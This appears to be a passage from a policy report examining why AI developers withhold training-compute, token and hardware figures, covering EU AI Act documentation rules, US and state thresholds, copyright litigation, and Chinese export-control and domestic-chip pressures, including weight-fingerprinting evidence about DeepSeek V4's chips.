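The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, including companies outside the EU that offer a model there for download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Most of the models discussed so far exceed that compute threshold.

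Each provider's main duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, is to draw up technical documentation and supply it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), training time and energy consumption. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

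Providers must also give some information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Neither disclosure has to include training compute.

A voluntary code of practice spells out how a provider can comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* specifies how precise each figure must be and who may see it:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
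|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Elapsed days, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
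| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The provider also has to describe how it measured or estimated the compute. A completed form would therefore contain a FLOP total and the method behind it, a combination that almost every open-weight release in Islam and Zaman's audit lacked. The chip-days would allow a second estimate of the compute, based on the hardware.

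The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) only encourages signatories to consider publishing this information. Officials who want it must state a legal basis and may request only what they strictly need. A provider could keep its documentation form on file for the required ten years without anyone asking for it.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they comply. Whether a company has signed is a poor guide to what it publishes. In the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM received full marks for compute, while Mistral and OpenAI received none.

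### The open-source exemption and the 10^25 line

Many open-weight developers don't have to document their compute for regulators. Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts a model from the documentation duties if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and the provider publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify, even though Meta publishes the weights, because it requires companies with very large numbers of users to get separate permission.

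The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models, but a developer can qualify for it without publishing the number of training tokens or the GPU-hours.

A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

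*Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the model is an exception, the provider also has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Training the invented model from the first section took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows its developer's duties under different licences, assuming the Commission hasn't designated the model, and how those duties would change if training had taken ten times as much compute.

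| Model | Document compute for regulators | Notify the Commission | Publish compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, qualifying open licence | No | No | No |
| 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, closed or restricted licence | Yes | No | No |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, any licence | Yes | Yes | No |

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. A model's inclusion would suggest that its training used a lot of compute, but would not show how much or establish a firm minimum, because the Commission can also designate smaller models.

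### What the public summary contains

Providers must publish the public summary for every general-purpose model, including exempt ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary's purpose as helping people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Providers have to name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but they give the amount of data only in broad ranges. The Spanish government's open data site, datos.gob.es (2025), lists the ranges for text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

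The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so it's useless for estimating compute. The top range gives a minimum, but a low one. If a model saw exactly 10 trillion tokens, its pretraining would reach 10^25 FLOP only with this many active parameters:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^13) = 167 billion

Few open-weight models are that large. For Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 95 billion active parameters, "more than 10 trillion tokens" would establish only that pretraining took at least 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Even this lower bound assumes that the range refers to tokens processed in training, not to dataset size.

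Providers may add more detail. For Apertus 1.5, the Apertus project selected the top range and also specified 17 trillion tokens, which is the kind of number an outsider needs.

Compliance has been slow. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models since August without a meaningful summary. When enforcement began, a year after the duty took effect, AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* and judged that about 20 more models should have had one. Most of the 38 it had graded got a C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

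The Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It reports, citing the news site Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating compliance. That investigation concerns information about data, so even strict enforcement wouldn't make compute figures public.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model, restrict its sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

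The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use enforcement powers if those fail. Models that reached the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, have until August 2027 to comply.

Two measures from July 2026 did not change who sees the compute figure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when they evaluate a model. It also generally bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained in proceedings. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. But the Commission's updated text of the Act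 shows no changes to Articles 51 to 53, so the 10^25 threshold, the exemption and the confidentiality rules remain.

### American thresholds

The United States briefly required some companies to report to the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies developing or planning to develop such models had to report on their training activities, their protection of the weights and their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

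Even this order didn't require companies to tell the public anything about compute. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but hadn't finalised it when President Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

State laws have since adopted the same threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends more openness about how developers acquire data, test models before release, keep them secure and track their effects. The list omits training compute, which the report instead presents as one possible way to decide which developers a law should cover. It describes such thresholds as imperfect but often necessary.

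California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing one, a developer must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. None of these documents has to state the training compute, although developers need to know roughly what it is to tell whether the law applies.

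New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that bring it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. It mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than disclose compute totals.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. The order itself creates no duty to report compute.

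### Do developers stay silent to avoid a threshold?

A developer whose training compute is close to 10^25 FLOP has an obvious reason not to publish a figure showing that it crossed that threshold. The reason is stronger for open-weight developers, because they can lose an exemption as well as gain new duties. But none of the companies mentioned a threshold in the explanations covered in the previous section, so the evidence for this motive is circumstantial.

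The best evidence would be an internal message that gives the threshold as the reason, or a Commission decision that a developer had failed to notify it of a model above the line. A change in disclosure at the right size would also help. If developers kept publishing figures for small models and stopped as they approached 10^25, avoidance would be a natural explanation. The record so far looks like this:

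| Model | Pretraining compute and the 10^25 line | Published inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above | FLOP total, GPU-hours, tokens |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (2026) | Above if it used more than 17.5 trillion tokens | Size |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Just below by the usual formula | Size, tokens |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below | FLOP total, GPU-hours, tokens |
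| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Probably under 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Size |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Below unless it used more than about 55 trillion tokens | Size, chips |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | Below unless it used more than about 280 trillion tokens | Size |

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B best fits the argument that developers omit figures to avoid reporting rules, since it probably crossed the compute threshold and Alibaba left out the token count that would show it. But Alibaba also left out the count for Flash-Next, which can't plausibly have come close, and Google and Meta did the same for small models. Avoidance might still explain this if a company wanted a uniform policy, since omitting the count only for its largest models would look suspicious. That version of the argument is hard to disprove because it predicts that companies will omit the count for models of every size.

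DeepSeek fits this explanation poorly because it published the token count that lets outsiders see how close V4-Pro is to the threshold. But it omitted the post-training figures that could show which side the model falls on, so the threshold may still have influenced what it disclosed.

Meta's total for Llama 3.1 is evidence against the argument, though not very strong. In July 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act, Meta published a figure almost four times the threshold. But the duties were still more than a year away, so disclosing it had no immediate legal consequences.

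The European Commission can demand a training compute figure that a developer hasn't published, and it can designate a model that it learns the provider should have reported. If the developer publishes the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, officials can estimate the compute from those. A company that hid that its model had crossed the reporting threshold would also risk a fine, and the Commission could still impose the duties the company was trying to avoid.

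This reply is persuasive but incomplete, because officials first need a reason to ask. A published total would give them one, and it would also alert journalists and rivals who might complain. A developer that doesn't publish the total might at least gain time.

Checking the answer is also difficult. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers the problem of verifying declared and undeclared training runs, and notes that complex architectures make compute harder to estimate. The Commission also allows a 30 per cent margin for estimates, so a developer whose training really took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith and conclude that it was below the threshold and had no duty to notify.

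The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high to explain much about which open-weight model developers disclose training compute. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would have needed about 175 trillion pretraining tokens to reach it. Even Llama 4 Behemoth would have used only about half the threshold amount in pretraining.

### Do copyright suits matter?

Copyright gives developers a much clearer reason to withhold information about data. In July 2023, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta over Llama 1. Their complaint relied on Meta's paper, which listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a training source. Meta's report on Llama 2, published later that month, described the data only as coming from publicly available sources.

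A list of sources is useful to plaintiffs because American law allows damages for each work a company infringed. A token count is much less useful because it gives the scale of the copying but doesn't identify any book or article, and a developer can reach the same count by repeating data. GPU-hours are less useful still, because they measure only how long the chips ran.

A FLOP total can reveal the token count. If Alibaba stated that pretraining Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B took 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP, anyone could divide by the 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP needed per trillion tokens and get 36 trillion tokens. A company that wanted to keep its token count secret would therefore have to withhold the FLOP total too.

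GPU-hours are a much poorer guide to token counts than FLOP totals are, because outsiders have to guess the utilisation. For Llama 4 Scout, the usual assumption of 30 to 50 per cent would have produced an estimate of 52 to 87 trillion tokens, while Meta reported about 40 trillion. Copyright concerns could therefore explain why a developer omits a token count or FLOP total, but they are a weak reason to withhold GPU-hours.

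OpenAI's disclosure fits this distinction, but NVIDIA's doesn't. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over its use of articles, and in 2025 OpenAI published GPU-hours for gpt-oss while describing the data only as "trillions of tokens". Authors sued NVIDIA in March 2024 over models trained on books. NVIDIA still gives token counts for Nemotron 3 and publishes much of the data, but it omits the GPU-hours.

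Meta's record is the most informative because it covers several releases. The company stopped naming its data sources around the time of the Kadrey suit but kept publishing token counts and GPU-hours for almost two more years, up to Llama 4, so the suit evidently didn't force it to hide either figure. When Meta dropped both in 2026, legal caution could have been a reason to withhold the token count, but it doesn't explain the missing GPU-hours.

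## Geopolitical reasons: export controls and domestic chips

One reason for keeping quiet about hardware applies to Chinese developers but not to American or European ones. The United States restricts which chips Chinese developers can buy, and China wants them to use domestic ones.

### What Chinese developers could lawfully buy

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the rules several times, and NVIDIA has twice designed slower chips to comply with them.

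| Date | Change in US rules | Best NVIDIA training chips open to Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | A100 |
| October 2022 | Licence for chips above limits on both speed and data exchange with other chips | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | No more limit on data exchange, so the A800 and H800 need a licence too | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Only weaker chips without a licence |
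| August 2025 | First licences for the H20 | H20, with a licence |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of licences for the H200 | H20 and H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Nothing above the limits without a licence |

The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The H20's peak 16-bit speed is about 0.15 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 15 per cent of the H800's. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also need a licence.

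For most of this period the rules covered shipments of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips located in another country. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get round the shipment limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

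The law firm gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay, which would move the date to mid-February 2027. Both dates could be right if only the data-centre requirement is delayed.

### What a hardware figure could expose

DeepSeek took little risk by disclosing in its V3 report that it used 2,048 H800s. Chinese companies could buy that chip until October 2023, and the number is modest. A developer in China that named Blackwell chips would be asked how it got them. Reporting a very large number of H800s could suggest that some were bought after the cut-off, and naming a location abroad would help identify the data-centre company.

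Less direct figures can also reveal details about the training cluster. Dividing GPU-hours by elapsed time gives its size, and emissions per GPU-hour could narrow down its location.

Suppliers may have more to lose from disclosure than developers do. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled a chip-diversion investigation involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys from NVIDIA. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite a Korean news report that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. They add that banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects. A supplier in that position is unlikely to want a customer to publish the type, number and location of its chips, even if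 every sale was lawful.

Nanos and colleagues also argue that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is better evidence that many contain AI chips. But the analysts' firm sells supply-chain data, and the trade figures don't identify any developer, though a developer's own report could link it to the chips.

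The legal risk is real, but no developer has given it as a reason for omitting hardware figures, so the motive is inferred.

### Pressure to use Chinese chips

ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* argues that DeepSeek, more than any other Chinese developer, was expected to prove that domestic chips were good enough. Ríos and colleagues cite a 2025 press report that Chinese authorities had urged the company to train its next model on Huawei hardware. Neither source cites a published government instruction.

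The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports, citing two people, that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority.

A company with that priority might prefer not to disclose that it still relies on NVIDIA or is having trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. Publishing GPU-hours would reveal such trouble. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but struggle with training them. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr attributed V4's delay partly to moving DeepSeek's training software from NVIDIA to Ascend.

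DeepSeek does share good news involving Huawei, telling customers at V4's launch that V4-Pro's price should fall considerably once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. This is consistent with DeepSeek wanting to look committed to domestic chips, but its motive for leaving out the training hardware is again inferred.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4

Press accounts conflict about V4's hardware, partly because they don't always separate pretraining, post-training and serving (running the finished model for users). Each stage can use different chips. Serving is the easiest to move to new chips because it needs only the forward pass.

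The technical report for *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't identify the chips used for training. It names NVIDIA and Huawei hardware only in connection with a software test, but its wording suggests that DeepSeek trained on NVIDIA chips. For the backward pass, which happens only in training, DeepSeek describes dividing work among "SMs", NVIDIA's abbreviation for the processor cores in its chips. For post-training, it refers to "our GPU cluster", whereas it calls Huawei's chips NPUs. DeepSeek evidently wrote training software for NVIDIA chips, but this doesn't rule out some training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

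On the day V4 was released, Gordon (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Ascend chips. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had trained it on NVIDIA chips. Ríos and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek used both, and note that DeepSeek itself hasn't disclosed any training on Ascend.

Gordon's account is the hardest to support. The V4 report doesn't confirm it, and Huawei's announcement of "full support" that day was about running DeepSeek's models. The Information later reported that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter at the earliest. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026), also a later report, describes full training on Ascend as a possible next step beyond serving. If DeepSeek was still waiting for those chips, it probably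 didn't use Ascend for most of V4's pretraining.

The most specific evidence comes from the weights. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and the hardware that generates them affects the pattern. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of the starting values. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from November 2026, describes a search for the chips and settings that would reproduce these traces. The traces in V4-Flash matched NVIDIA's B200 or B300, Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and those in V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, Blackwell chips with 152. The traces in DeepSeek-V3 matched the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H800 that DeepSeek had named.

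The matches are unlikely to be due to chance. In a search of about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Specially configured AMD chips remain a possible alternative for V4-Pro, though Unemployment Labs considers this very unlikely and ruled them out for V4-Flash.

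The test shows only which chip created the starting values, which is a very small part of a training run. DeepSeek could have created them on Blackwell chips and then trained on something else, but it's hard to see why it would. The simplest reading is that DeepSeek did most or all of the pretraining on Blackwell chips. This reading contradicts part of ChinaTalk's account, which said DeepSeek was limited to Hopper chips.

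The weights don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Unemployment Labs notes that no licences to export Blackwell chips to China have been reported, but DeepSeek could have rented them abroad before the November rule. The finding is therefore not evidence of smuggling.

Knowing the chip also makes the missing GPU-hours easier to estimate. A GB200's 16-bit peak is about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per GPU. At 35 per cent utilisation, V4-Pro's estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining would have taken:

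9.7 × 10^24 ÷ (2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600) = 3.1 million GPU-hours

The earlier estimate, which assumed H800s, was 7.9 million. Most of the difference comes from the type of chip, which DeepSeek did not specify.

### Post-training V4 on Ascend

In June 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported the Shenzhen government's claim that V4-Pro had been post-trained on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper released in July, probably describes the same project, since the model, chip and city match. The paper credits a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, so "Huawei-led" is the press's description.

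The team started from DeepSeek's released V4 weights. It trained them further on texts about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and then fine-tuned them on about 10,000 example answers. The training adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is a demanding test of the hardware. V4-Pro's average score on four operations research tests rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent.

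DeepSeek did none of this training itself. The paper doesn't cover V4's original pretraining or the specialist models that DeepSeek used in post-training, and it leaves reinforcement learning to future work. It shows that a model of this size can be post-trained on Ascend chips, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them.

Low utilisation may explain why a developer might not want to publish its Ascend hours. With existing open-source settings, the team got 11.7 per cent utilisation on V4-Pro. After rewriting much of the software, it reached 34.2 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek achieved with V3 on NVIDIA chips. In the profiled run, communication between chips took 52 per cent of the measured chip time. At 11.7 per cent utilisation, the same job would have needed 2.9 times as many chip-hours.

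Pretraining also takes far more compute. An Ascend 910C peaks at about 0.75 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Even at 34.2 per cent utilisation, V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 10.5 million chip-hours, or more than 14 months on 1,000 chips.

### Why Z.ai names Ascend

Ríos and colleagues found only one notable developer, Z.ai, that named Ascend in its training documentation. Their keyword search is weak evidence by itself, but Z.ai also announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend hardware.

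Z.ai risks little by saying this because it has been on the United States' Entity List since January 2025, and American suppliers already need a licence to sell it restricted technology. Naming Ascend also shows customers and officials in China that the company can manage without NVIDIA's chips.

Z.ai named the NVIDIA chips behind GLM-130B in 2022 but has been less open about its language models since. Unemployment Labs found that the newest GLM model it could read matched NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Z.ai therefore now seems to name its hardware when the chips are Chinese and to leave it out when they may be American. The delivery company Meituan also advertised its independence from ordinary GPUs. It reported training LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods" (clusters of specialised AI chips) but did not name the maker.

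These cases make DeepSeek's silence about its chips more informative. Chinese officials would have welcomed an announcement that V4 was pretrained on Ascend, whereas disclosing the use of Blackwell chips could have caused trouble in both China and the United States. The omission therefore fits Blackwell better, though it doesn't prove which chips DeepSeek used.

### How much geopolitics explains

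DeepSeek is the best example supporting the geopolitical explanation. It named the chips it used for V2, V3 and R1, but not for V4, its first model whose weight format matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It still published V4's size and token count, which make its total training FLOP easy to estimate.

The explanation predicts this, because a FLOP total doesn't identify a chip, a supplier or a location. A total could raise suspicion only if the run were too large for the chips a company could lawfully buy. V4-Pro's pretraining would have taken about 52 million chip-hours on H20s at 35 per cent utilisation, or three months on 24,000 chips. That is a lot of chips, but not enough for the total alone to show a breach of export controls.

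Export controls explain other Chinese developers' omissions less well. Alibaba named no chips in its first Qwen report in September 2023, when it could still buy H800s. In 2026 it stopped disclosing its token count, which reveals nothing about chips. Moonshot and MiniMax named the H800 in 2025, well after NVIDIA had lost the right to sell it freely in China. Export controls evidently don't stop developers from naming chips they could have bought legally.

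The evidence is mixed for the narrower explanation that developers omit only chips they would have trouble accounting for. Unemployment Labs lists a chip that Moonshot disclosed for Kimi K2 and K2.5, which match Hopper, but none for Kimi K3, which matches Blackwell. It lists no disclosed chip even for MiniMax's M2.7, which still matches Hopper, so MiniMax seems to have stopped naming chips before it changed them.

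American and European developers, including Meta, Google and Mistral, omit many of the same figures without facing any of these limits. Even NVIDIA, which has little reason to hide that it uses its own chips, gives no GPU-hours for Nemotron 3. These companies' reasons could also apply to Chinese developers, so geopolitics is at most an additional reason for some of them to withhold details of their hardware.
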